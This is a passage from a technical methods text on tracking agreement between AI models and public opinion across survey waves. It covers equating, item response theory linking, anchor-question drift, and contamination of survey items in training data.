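An agreement tracker can repeat the mistake even if the wording of its anchor questions stays the same. People answer a questionnaire in order, so a question about trust in technology companies may get different answers if it now follows ten questions about the dangers of AI. When researchers ask the model each question in a new conversation, as they often do, the new order affects only people's answers.

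Equating carries such an error directly into the result. In the chained example, suppose the anchors had moved to a less favourable place in the wave 2 questionnaire, which lowered average agreement on them from 72 to 69. A new-form score of 70 would then convert to 66, the old average. The analyst would conclude that agreement had not changed and that all 4 points of the rise came from an easier form. Keeping the anchors in one block at the start of every questionnaire would prevent this, because no new question could come before them.

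## Linking scales with item response theory

Equating converts total scores, so researchers must work out a new conversion whenever the question set changes. Item response theory (IRT) instead predicts the answer to each question from a trait of the respondent and a few properties of the question, so respondents can be placed on the same scale even if they answered different questions.

### The model for a single answer

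The most widely used version for answers with two outcomes is the two-parameter logistic model:

$$\Pr(y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

On a mathematics test, $y_{ij} = 1$ means that respondent $i$ answered question $j$ correctly, and the trait $\theta_i$ is the respondent's ability. The question has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For someone whose ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% if the discrimination is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so a question with high discrimination separates stronger from weaker respondents more sharply. The Rasch model is a simpler version in which all questions have the same discrimination.

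Many survey questions have several ordered options, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For these, the graded response model uses one curve for each boundary between options:

$$\Pr(y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_{jk})}}$$

The probability of choosing option $k$ is the probability of choosing $k$ or higher minus the probability of choosing $k + 1$ or higher. For example, a question might have four options, a discrimination of 1, and boundaries at −1, 0 and 1.5. A respondent at 0.5 then has an 82% chance of choosing the second option or higher, a 62% chance of choosing the third or higher, and a 27% chance of choosing the fourth. The four options therefore have probabilities of 18, 20, 35 and 27%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, notes that such models are still uncommon in that field, where most questions have a right answer.

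### An opinion scale and a match scale

IRT can measure human-AI agreement in two ways, and the trait means something different in each.

On an opinion scale, people and models are both respondents, and their answers are the data. The trait being measured might run from left to right. A question's "difficulty" is the point on the scale at which a respondent is equally likely to say yes or no. The smaller the distance between the model's position and the public's average position, the closer their agreement.

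On a match scale, only models are respondents. The data record whether each model's answer matched people's answer, for example the majority's choice. The trait is the model's tendency to match people, and a question's difficulty is how hard people's answer is to match. A higher position on the scale always means closer agreement.

A strongly liberal model and a strongly conservative one could have the same position on the match scale but be at opposite ends of the opinion scale.

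In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) placed 40 language models and 16 United States Supreme Court justices on one opinion scale. They asked the language models how they would rule on 1,749 cases decided since 2006, then fitted one IRT model to those answers and the justices' votes. Every language model fell to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, but most looked fairly moderate. The researchers also compared language models with American voters on 46 survey questions, using a different statistical technique. In that comparison, every language model was on the Democratic side, and some were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. A language model's position therefore depends on the comparison group, the questions and the method.

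A model and a public can also be close on an opinion scale but disagree on particular questions. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models with moderate overall positions often combined strong views in opposite directions. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Its average could be close to that of a public with moderate views on all four issues.

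### Why separate fits have different scales

The two-parameter formula uses only the product $a(\theta - b)$. Stretching the scale by a factor $A$ and shifting it by $B$ leaves this product unchanged, as long as the discriminations shrink to compensate:

$$\theta^* = A\theta + B, \qquad b^* = Ab + B, \qquad a^* = \frac{a}{A} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad a^*(\theta^* - b^*) = a(\theta - b)$$

Every choice of $A$ and $B$ predicts the same answers, so the data can't determine which is right. Software usually fixes the scale by setting the respondents' average trait to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

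This causes trouble when researchers fit each wave separately. If every model in wave 2 matches people better than every model in wave 1, the average on the match scale will still be 0 in both waves. The questions will look easier instead, because the new models match people on them more often. Researchers can recover the change by using anchor questions.

The simplest way to do this is mean/sigma linking, which chooses the slope and intercept that give the anchors the same average difficulty and the same spread on both scales:

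$$A = \frac{SD(b_{\text{old}})}{SD(b_{\text{new}})}, \qquad B = \bar b_{\text{old}} - A\,\bar b_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose there are three anchors:

| | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | New difficulty after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Anchor 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The old difficulties are 1 apart and the new ones are 0.8 apart, so the slope is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The average difficulty is 0 on the old scale and −0.1 on the new one, so the intercept is 0 − 1.25 × (−0.1) = 0.125. A model at 0.5 on the new scale is therefore at 1.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.75 on the old one. The average wave 2 model, at 0 on its own scale, is at 0.125 on the old scale, so average agreement has risen slightly.

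Skipping this step would distort an opinion scale too. Suppose the same conversion applies and the two waves gave these positions:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2, own scale | Wave 2, old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Model | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.75 |
| Distance | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The model and the public both moved 0.25 to the right, so the distance between them stayed the same. Without linking, the model seems to have moved closer to the public. The distance depends only on the slope, because the intercept cancels when one position is subtracted from the other. Finding out which side moved requires both the slope and the intercept.

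Mean/sigma linking is easy to calculate but sensitive to a single bad estimate. If the third anchor's new difficulty had been 1.3 instead of 0.7, the slope would have been 0.90 and the intercept −0.09. The model at 0.5 would then have converted to 0.36 instead of 0.75. The method also ignores the discriminations, although they affect how often respondents at each level match.

### Matching whole curves

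Characteristic-curve methods use everything the model has estimated about the anchors. Each anchor has a curve showing the probability of a match at every level of the trait. The analyst converts the new curves with a trial slope and intercept, measures how far they lie from the old ones, and searches for the values that bring them closest together. The two standard methods, named after their inventors, measure the difference in different ways:

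$$\text{Haebara:}\quad \int \sum_j \Big[P_j^{\text{old}}(\theta) - P_j^{\text{new}}(\theta)\Big]^2 w(\theta)\,d\theta$$

$$\text{Stocking-Lord:}\quad \int \Big[\sum_j P_j^{\text{old}}(\theta) - \sum_j P_j^{\text{new}}(\theta)\Big]^2 w(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $P_j^{\text{new}}$ is anchor $j$'s new curve after the trial conversion, and $w(\theta)$ gives more weight to the levels of the trait that matter most. Haebara's method compares the anchors' curves one by one, while Stocking and Lord's compares their sums.

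Suppose that at some level of the trait, one anchor's new curve is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low. The totals agree, so the Stocking-Lord difference is zero, and the method may produce a conversion that fits the individual anchors badly. Haebara's difference is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. But because Haebara's method squares each gap, an anchor that is off by 0.3 counts nine times as much as one off by 0.1. A single question whose meaning has changed can therefore pull the whole scale toward it.

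A robust version of Haebara's method reduces this influence by penalising large gaps roughly in proportion to their size. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, used it to link four quarterly rounds of the Duolingo English Test, each with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test takers. They also removed the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors and recalculated, up to five times. The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all four rounds. An opinion tracker can spare far fewer anchors, since one with 20 would lose two on the first pass.

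The slope and intercept are estimates. An error in the intercept shifts all converted scores by the same amount, while an error in the slope stretches or compresses the scale, so high and low scores can be wrong in opposite directions. To account for this uncertainty, Jewsbury and colleagues calculated the link 200 times for each round, using a different plausible set of question parameters each time. A tracker that converts its scores with a single slope and intercept and reports only the sampling error will understate the uncertainty in changes between waves.

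### Fitting the waves together

Joint calibration, also called concurrent calibration, avoids the conversion by fitting all waves at once. It holds each anchor item's difficulty and discrimination constant across waves, which puts everyone on one scale.

The method depends on those parameters staying constant. If an anchor has become easier to match, its estimated difficulty will fall between the old and new values, and scores in both waves will be slightly wrong. The analyst must also let each wave have its own average trait, as Jewsbury and colleagues did in their combined analysis. Assuming a single average for all waves would pull the waves' estimates toward each other and hide part of the change.

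Under joint calibration, adding wave 5 also changes the estimated parameters of the anchors, and therefore the scores for waves 1 to 4. A model's published score of 0.40 might become 0.35 even though the model has answered no new questions.

Tests on simulated and real exams have not shown that either joint calibration or linking separate fits is clearly better. *Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters* varied the number of test takers (1,000 or 3,000 per form), the number of common questions (10 or 20) and the difference in ability between the groups. Joint calibration had less error more often than not, but the report does not recommend abandoning separate fits on that evidence. *A Comparison of Linking and Concurrent Calibration Under Item Response Theory* (1998) found that characteristic-curve linking recovered the parameters more accurately than joint calibration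 when there were few common questions, as is usual in an opinion tracker.

### Holding the anchors fixed

In fixed-parameter calibration, the analyst estimates the anchors' parameters once and never changes them. New questions get parameters that fit the existing scale, so old scores stay as published.

If the first wave gave an anchor the wrong difficulty, reusing its parameters carries the error into every later wave. Reuse also requires a stronger assumption than linking does. As Jewsbury and colleagues explain, it assumes that each question has stayed the same, whereas a slope and intercept fitted to all the anchors only require them to be stable as a group. Some software also keeps the original assumption about the average trait, which pulls the estimate for a new group with a higher average back toward the old one.

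Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, applied fixed-parameter calibration to language models. Developers keep releasing new benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and nobody wants to run hundreds of old models on each one. The method has four steps:

1. Fit an IRT model to the first benchmark, using the answers of a group of reference models.
2. Sort the questions into clusters with similar parameters and keep one representative of each as an anchor.
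3. When a new benchmark arrives, estimate its parameters with all earlier anchors fixed, then choose anchors from it as well.
4. Give later models only the anchors, estimate their traits, and predict their scores on the full benchmarks.

The researchers tested this on 395 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores on average. Joint calibration was no more accurate, although it required more work with every added benchmark.

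Fixed-parameter calibration gave only a modest gain over a simpler method. On the leaderboard data, its rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for 100 questions chosen at random from each benchmark. On MMLU, both methods reached 0.98. The study simulated the passage of time by adding existing benchmarks in random order, so it shows that errors need not build up as a test grows, but not how well the method works when questions change over the years.

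The hardest requirement for an agreement tracker to meet is having enough reference models. On the leaderboard, 25 models gave unstable results, and predictions became reliable only at around 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough. Habba and colleagues conclude that accurate calibration takes at least dozens of models. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine, which would be too few for a match scale. An opinion scale doesn't have this problem, because thousands of survey respondents supply the data for estimating the questions' parameters.

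### Linking through models that answered everything

Respondents who answered both sets of questions can also link two scales. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* to build ATLAS, a system that needs far fewer questions because it picks the most informative ones for each model. Fitting thousands of questions at once would have taken too much computing power, so they divided 5,600 questions from the HellaSwag benchmark into 50 subsets and fitted each one separately. The same 3,467 models had answered every subset, so the researchers lined up the scales by matching the average and spread of the models' traits.

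An archived model snapshot can answer the questions from wave 1 and wave 2 on the same afternoon, even if the two sets have no question in common. This would rarely be practical with people, who, unlike models, get tired and remember earlier questions.

On a match scale, though, this kind of link can hide changes in public opinion. An unchanged model's ability on science questions stays the same because the correct answers do, but it can match people less often because they have changed their minds. Suppose opinion moves away from 30 archived models between waves. A link that holds their traits constant would make the new questions appear harder to match, and the opinion change would disappear from the results. To avoid this, researchers have to ask the same wave's public both sets of questions and score the models against those answers. They could give each set to a random half of the sample.

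Parameters estimated from old models may also fit newer ones less well. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a science benchmark, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested the calibration on 322 later ones. With their strictest stopping rule, the average error in the trait was 0.126, compared with 0.084 in a test on randomly selected models. The error in predicted accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points. An error of that size is tolerable for ranking models but larger than many of the changes an agreement tracker is meant to detect.

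### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each benchmark plays the role of a single question, and the formula predicts the model's score on it:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

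$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ its slope. The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few early models shared benchmarks with recent ones, but models in between linked them through overlapping benchmarks. To keep these links strong, they excluded any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scale again has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which determines the slope and intercept for every other model. It warns that absolute values mean nothing on their own and that it may revisit the two reference points.

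Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models score well enough on them to show where the curve begins to rise. A survey question that almost all or almost no models match would be equally hard to place on a match scale.

### When no answer is right

Habba and colleagues used fixed-parameter calibration to measure correctness, and ATLAS and the Epoch index also measure it. All three use questions with answer keys, and a better model gets more of them right, but opinion questions have no right answer.

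On a match scale, people's answers replace the answer key and the mathematics stays the same, but whether the formula is suitable depends on what counts as a match. Suppose 60% of people say yes to a question, and each response records whether the model matched one randomly chosen person. No model can match more than 60% of the time, yet the two-parameter curve rises to 100%. Recording whether the model matched the majority removes that limit but treats a 51% majority like a 99% one. A third option is to use the agreement score for the question, such as 0.75, as a fractional response. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) develops an IRT model for such fractional responses, although for abilities rather than opinions.

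How hard it is to match people on a question also depends on which models are in the pool. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) studied whether language models agree with one another more than expected. Earlier research had found a great deal of excess agreement among 72 models on MMLU. When Jo and colleagues accounted for differences in question difficulty, much of it vanished, and some correlations between models turned slightly negative.

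That could mean the models were more independent than they had seemed, but the result also depended on which models were in the pool. There was almost no sign of excess agreement when the pool contained only OpenAI's models. It reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, which showed that some questions were hard for OpenAI's models in particular. With too little variety in the pool, the IRT model had attributed the shared behavior of OpenAI's models to the questions.

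The same could happen on a match scale. If all the reference models lean to the left, questions with conservative majorities will look hard to match, and the difficulty estimates will absorb the lean that the tracker was supposed to measure. If developers later correct the lean in all their models at once, separate fits will show those questions becoming easier. A varied pool of reference models helps, and so does keeping the raw agreement scores, which don't depend on other models.

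A single trait may not be enough either. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied IRT to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, answered by 192 models. They found three broad traits: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, so averaging the two scores would have hidden both tendencies. Agreement with people could also divide by topic, for instance between economic and religious questions. Separate scales for each topic would show this, but they need more questions. Each question also has to belong to only one topic because, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, a question that reflects two traits can distort the results.

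### Putting people and models on one opinion scale

An opinion scale can be fitted without an answer key, but the data then can't determine which end is which. Reversing the sign of every position and every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged, because $(-a)(-\theta) = a\theta$. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) places political attitudes in 155 countries on common scales, and it faced this problem because a survey wave that shares no questions with any other wave, even indirectly, can be fitted in either direction. To settle the direction of each question before fitting, the researchers had a language model answer it in the role of people with various political views. Aldahoul and colleagues instead fixed the conservative justice Antonin Scalia on the positive side and the liberal justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative side. In an agreement tracker, a reversed wave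 would make it look as if the public and the model had swapped sides.

A more serious difficulty is that questions may not work the same way for people and models. IRT assumes that a question's parameters hold for every group of respondents. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) illustrates this assumption with a mathematics test given to native English speakers and English learners. A long word problem could be harder for the learners even if both groups are equally good at mathematics.

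Models differ from people in how they use answer scales as well as in their opinions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared models with people on questionnaires that include reverse-worded statements, where agreeing indicates the opposite attitude. All the language models used a narrower range of the answer scale than people did. Four of the models built for predicting decisions also agreed more than people did with both ordinary and reversed statements. In a graded response model fitted to people, these habits would show up as differences in opinion. A language model that avoids the extreme options, for example, would look more moderate than its choice of sides suggests.

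As a precaution, analysts can estimate the questions' parameters from people alone, then hold them fixed while placing the models on the scale. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) takes this approach with an ability test for college students. Fixing the parameters prevents unusual models from distorting the public's positions, but it doesn't make the models' own positions valid. Analysts also have to check whether a model's answers follow the expected pattern. If a model agrees with mild and extreme statements on the same side about equally often, its position on the scale means little.

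Unusual response patterns can mislead even when all the respondents are human. American legislators on the far left or right sometimes vote with the other party against their own party's bills because the bills don't go far enough. *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) shows that standard methods then place these legislators too close to the middle. An AI model with an uncommon mix of positions could look moderate for the same reason.

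Refusals need separate treatment because a model that declines to answer has not taken a middle position. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) fits a two-stage model that first estimates how likely an LLM is to refuse each question and then estimates its stance from the answers it gives. An update that makes the LLM refuse more often would then change its estimated tendency to refuse without necessarily moving its estimated stance toward the center.

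### Equal scores, different traits

Two models can match people on the same number of questions and still receive different trait estimates. In an example from Li and colleagues, two models both answered 83.3% of the WinoGrande questions correctly, but one had an estimated ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on the harder questions.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, warn that such differences are easy to misread. Average accuracy treats all questions as equally informative, while IRT defines ability through a particular statistical model. They argue that neither definition is simply correct, and that evaluators must explain which one they mean and why. They also doubt that AI systems meet IRT's assumptions. IRT treats leftover errors as random, but an AI system's answers can shift systematically with a question's wording or format, or with the surrounding conversation.

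A small example shows where the difference comes from. In the two-parameter model, the estimated trait is the value of $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\sum_j a_j\, y_j = \sum_j a_j\, P_j(\theta)$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Each match counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. Take four questions with a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A model that matches people only on the first two has an estimated trait of about 0.86. A model that matches only on the last two is at −0.86. Their raw scores are both 50%.

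Li and colleagues reply that IRT estimates are more consistent than raw accuracy. They repeatedly divided each benchmark's questions into two random halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 using raw accuracy and 0.981 using IRT ability. The improvement was smaller on the other four benchmarks. It was much larger between related tests, such as college and high-school chemistry, where the correlation was 0.439 using raw accuracy and 0.904 using ability. This suggests that the extra information is real, at least for knowledge and reasoning.

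The reply is weaker for opinion questions. A hard chemistry question is good evidence of chemistry knowledge, so giving it more influence makes sense. On a match scale, the most influential questions are those that best separate models that tend to match more overall from models that tend to match less. A question about abortion might do this poorly and still matter more to readers than any other question in the survey. More consistent rankings don't justify giving it less weight.

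The Rasch model avoids the problem because it assumes that all questions discriminate equally, so AI models with equal raw scores on the same set of questions always get equal trait estimates. But it fits badly if the questions differ in how well they separate AI models.

Another solution is to use IRT for linking and then convert the result back into agreement on a fixed set of questions, with weights $w_j$ that the researchers choose openly:

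$$\hat A(\theta) = \sum_j w_j\, P_j(\theta)$$

With the three anchors from the linking example, equal weights and discriminations of 1, a model at 0.25 on the old scale would match people on 55% of questions, and a model at 0.75 would match them on 66%. A rise of 11 percentage points is easier to understand than a rise of 0.5 on a scale without units. Both calculations use the same questions and weights, so none of the rise comes from mix change.

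## When the anchor questions themselves change

Equating and linking both assume that the anchors work the same way in every wave. Item drift is a change over time in how a question works, apart from any change in the people or models answering it. Researchers can usually spot drift in one anchor by comparing it with the others, but if all the anchors drift together, the answers look as if the respondents had changed.

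### Why shared drift is invisible

In the two-parameter model, the chance of a yes depends on $a_j(\theta - b_j)$. Suppose every anchor becomes easier to say yes to by the same amount $c$. Then

$$a_j\big[\theta - (b_j - c)\big] = a_j\big[(\theta + c) - b_j\big]$$

If people stay the same and every anchor question becomes easier by $c$, the expected answers to every anchor are the same as if the questions had stayed the same and everyone had moved up the scale by $c$. A larger sample therefore doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

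Suppose the anchor questions are about stricter rules for AI, and $c$ is 0.3. Then 57% of people in the middle of the scale now say yes to a question that used to divide them evenly. The public may have come to want stricter rules, or "AI" may have made people think of film recommendations in wave 1 and autonomous agents in wave 2, so that people with the same attitude to regulation are now judging something else. New questions can't distinguish these explanations, because they have no wave 1 difficulty to compare with.

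On a match scale, lower difficulty means that models match people more often. Replaying an archived snapshot helps explain a drop in difficulty. If the snapshot also matches the new public more often than it matched the old one, something has changed on the human side, though it could be either people's opinions or how they read the questions.

The data can show whether anchors have drifted relative to one another. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain that when questions discriminate equally, a shift in the respondents changes the apparent difficulty of every question by the same amount. If one anchor has become 0.5 easier relative to another, at least one of the two has drifted, though the answers don't show which. If no anchor has moved relative to the rest, they may still all have drifted by the same amount.

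### What makes a question drift

Events can change what a question means. King (2008), in *Interpersonal and Cross-Cultural Incomparability in Survey Research*, gives the example of President George W. Bush's approval rating, which rose from 55% just before the attacks of September 11, 2001 to 90% after them. King asks whether opinion had changed massively or people were interpreting the same question differently. "Handling his job" may have meant taxes and schools before the attacks and national defence afterwards.

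Public debate can also settle a question. Once nearly everyone agrees that children need protection from some product, a question about it no longer separates supporters of regulation from opponents, so its discrimination falls along with its difficulty. Moving a question within the questionnaire can also change how people answer it, as happened in the 1986 reading test.

AI models have a further source of drift, because they may have seen the questions or the results during training.

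### Leaked questions and results

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait that each question measures. When the researchers hid the most important word in a question, models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When asked to answer so as to reach a particular score, several recent models missed it by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average.

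Much of this could be understanding rather than memory. A psychologist who had never seen the questionnaire could guess that "is reserved" measures extraversion. Han and colleagues gave models only a questionnaire's name and a question's number and asked them to reproduce the question's text. On average, the models' attempts were no closer to the original than a general description of the trait would be, though GPT-5 came considerably closer.

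Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found less cause for concern. They had 37 models answer a Lithuanian workplace survey in the role of real employees. No model could recite more than 4.7% of the questions word for word, and recall was unrelated to how closely a model's answers resembled people's. But the questions were in Lithuanian and the employees' individual answers had not been published before, so the result is weak evidence about an English-language poll with widely published percentages.

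For an agreement tracker, leaked results matter more than leaked questions, because a model that has memorised the percentages can reproduce them. Errors in the published data can reveal this kind of memorisation. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models to look for benchmark questions whose official answer was wrong. One reward model, a program that rates other models' responses, agreed with the wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with leaked data, but also with developers tuning the model too closely to these benchmarks. Opinion polls have no wrong answers, but their sampling error can be used in a similar way, because a model that reproduces one poll's chance deviations from larger surveys was probably trained on that poll's results.

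Another check compares surveys from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the same ten questions from a German election survey in 2021 and 2025, using a model whose cutoff was June 2024. A much better match in 2021 would suggest that survey results had leaked into the training data, but it could also mean that German opinion had since moved away from the model's answers.

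Test designers guard against leaks by keeping some questions unexposed. In its simulations, *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) always keeps at least five questions in the pool that no candidate has seen, and uses them to estimate the candidates' average ability. A tracker could include some anchors in every wave without ever publishing them. If new models improve on the published anchors but not on the unpublished ones, leakage is a likely explanation. This protection is imperfect because questions sent to a commercial model still pass through its provider's servers.

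Models may also recognise that they are taking a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study by Salecha and colleagues in which models described themselves in more socially desirable terms as they answered more questions from a personality test. The shift reached 1.2 standard deviations and was larger in more capable models. If a tracker puts all its questions in one conversation, a new model's greater ability to recognise tests could look like a change in its views. Asking each question in a new conversation reduces this risk.

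### Finding a drifted anchor

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that respondents with the same trait level answer a question differently depending on their group. To detect drift, researchers treat the waves as the groups. They have to compare people with similar overall positions across waves, because if the public has come to favour stricter rules, the raw percentage in support will rise even on sound anchors.

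The Mantel-Haenszel test does this with simple counts. Suppose there are five anchors, and the fifth asks whether the government should be able to order an AI system shut down. A widely reported accident happens between the waves. The researchers sort respondents by how often they said yes to the other four anchors:

| Yes answers to the other four | Wave 1, yes / no | Wave 2, yes / no | Odds ratio |
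|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20 / 180 | 50 / 150 | 3 |
| 2 | 50 / 150 | 100 / 100 | 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 100 / 100 | 150 / 50 | 3 |

In the first row, the odds of a yes rose from 20/180 to 50/150, so they tripled. The test combines the rows into one odds ratio:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k} = \frac{97.5}{32.5} = 3$$

For each row $k$, $A_k$ and $B_k$ count the yes and no answers in wave 2, $C_k$ and $D_k$ count those in wave 1, and $N_k$ is the total. A ratio of 1 would mean no drift. If the odds had stayed the same within each row, about 235 of the 470 yes answers would have come from wave 2, but 300 did, far more than chance would explain. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the question has become roughly 1.1 units easier to agree with, relative to the other four.

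The test can miss drift that goes in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale, because the differences in the rows then cancel out. Logistic regression can detect this by letting the difference between waves vary with the score. The number of yes answers is also only a stand-in for the trait. Wallin and Huang point out that if questions discriminate unequally, people with equal totals can differ systematically between groups, which may cause false alarms. Drift in the other four anchors would also distort the comparison.

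### How one anchor can reverse a trend

Here are the same five anchors after fitting a Rasch model to each wave separately. A higher position means more support for stricter rules. Because all questions discriminate equally, linking the waves requires only one number, the average difference between the old and new difficulties.

| Anchor | Wave 1 difficulty | Wave 2 difficulty, own scale | Difference | Apparent drift, linked on all five | Apparent drift, linked on the first four |
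|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.88 | −0.12 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.08 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 | −0.88 | −1.10 |
| Average | | | +0.12 | | |

The average wave 2 respondent is at 0 on that wave's own scale. Linking on all five anchors puts this person at +0.12 on the old scale, so the public seems to have moved toward stricter rules. Linking without the fifth anchor puts the same person at −0.10, so the public seems to have moved slightly away from stricter rules.

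Iterative removal, which testing experts call purification, finds the fifth anchor in three steps:

1. Link the waves using all the anchors and calculate how far each one has drifted.
2. Remove the anchor with the largest drift and link again.
3. Repeat until none of the remaining anchors stands out.

In the first round, the four sound anchors all appear to have become about 0.2 harder. With 1,000 people in each wave, drifts of that size could be statistically significant, in which case discarding every flagged anchor at once would leave none. If only the worst anchor is removed, the other four no longer appear to have drifted.

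Robust linking gives the same result without removing any anchors. The median of the five differences is −0.10, however far the fifth anchor has moved. Wallin and Huang show that when questions discriminate equally, the median minimizes the total absolute drift.

Both methods assume most anchors are stable. But the table would look the same if the public had moved a full unit toward stricter rules while the fifth anchor stayed the same and the other four became 1.1 units harder to agree with. The estimated trend is −0.10 if most anchors are stable, +0.12 if the anchors' drifts average zero, and +1.00 if only the fifth is stable. As Wallin and Huang stress, the responses alone can't justify any of these assumptions.

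The choice of anchor question can affect how much the other questions appear to differ in difficulty between groups. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students who took a 13-question exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first question as the anchor, almost all the others appeared to differ in difficulty between the groups. Using the tenth question instead kept the pattern of differences but shifted them all together.

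### Invariance and the risk of discarding real change

Measurement invariance means that questions work the same way in every group or wave. Under full invariance, every anchor keeps its difficulty and discrimination. Partial invariance allows some questions to change while the others keep the scale comparable. Approximate invariance allows every question to drift, assuming the drifts are small and centred on zero. Partial invariance suits the example. The fifth anchor stays in the survey with a separate difficulty in each wave, but it no longer affects the link between waves.

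These methods treat a question as faulty if its results change differently from the others. That often makes sense on a mathematics test, where a sudden improvement on one question suggests that it has leaked. But the public can change its mind about one issue and not the rest. After the accident, many people may really have decided that the government should be able to shut down AI systems. For someone in the middle of the scale, the chance of answering yes to the fifth question rose from 27% to 50%, while the chance for each of the others fell by about 2 points. A trend based on the other four anchors would show a slight decline in support for regulation and omit the survey's most important finding.

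An analyst should remove a suspect anchor from the link but keep it in the agreement score. If the public's support rose from 27% to 50% and the model said yes 60% of the time in both waves, agreement on that question rose from 67 to 90. The rise is real whether people changed their opinions or how they read the question.

Researchers can't tell which it was from the original answers alone. They could ask some respondents what they had in mind, or give a random half of the sample a version of the question that specifies which AI systems it covers. If support is high only for the original wording, the accident has probably changed what people picture when they read it.

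### People and models on one scale

An opinion scale that includes people and models needs invariance between people and models as well as between waves. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes this as necessary for any valid comparison, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites work by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three models a standard personality test. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. Even so, they sometimes scored well on the usual measure of consistency.

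In the Lithuanian study, a simple classifier could distinguish the models' questionnaires from the employees' almost perfectly. The models' answers also varied less within a questionnaire, with an average standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for people.

Scoring models with question parameters estimated from people assumes invariance without testing it, so it doesn't solve the problem. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) uses this approach for exam questions and describes the resulting abilities as directly comparable with people's. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) also starts from a scale calibrated on people, but acknowledges that it has not established invariance between human and model responses.

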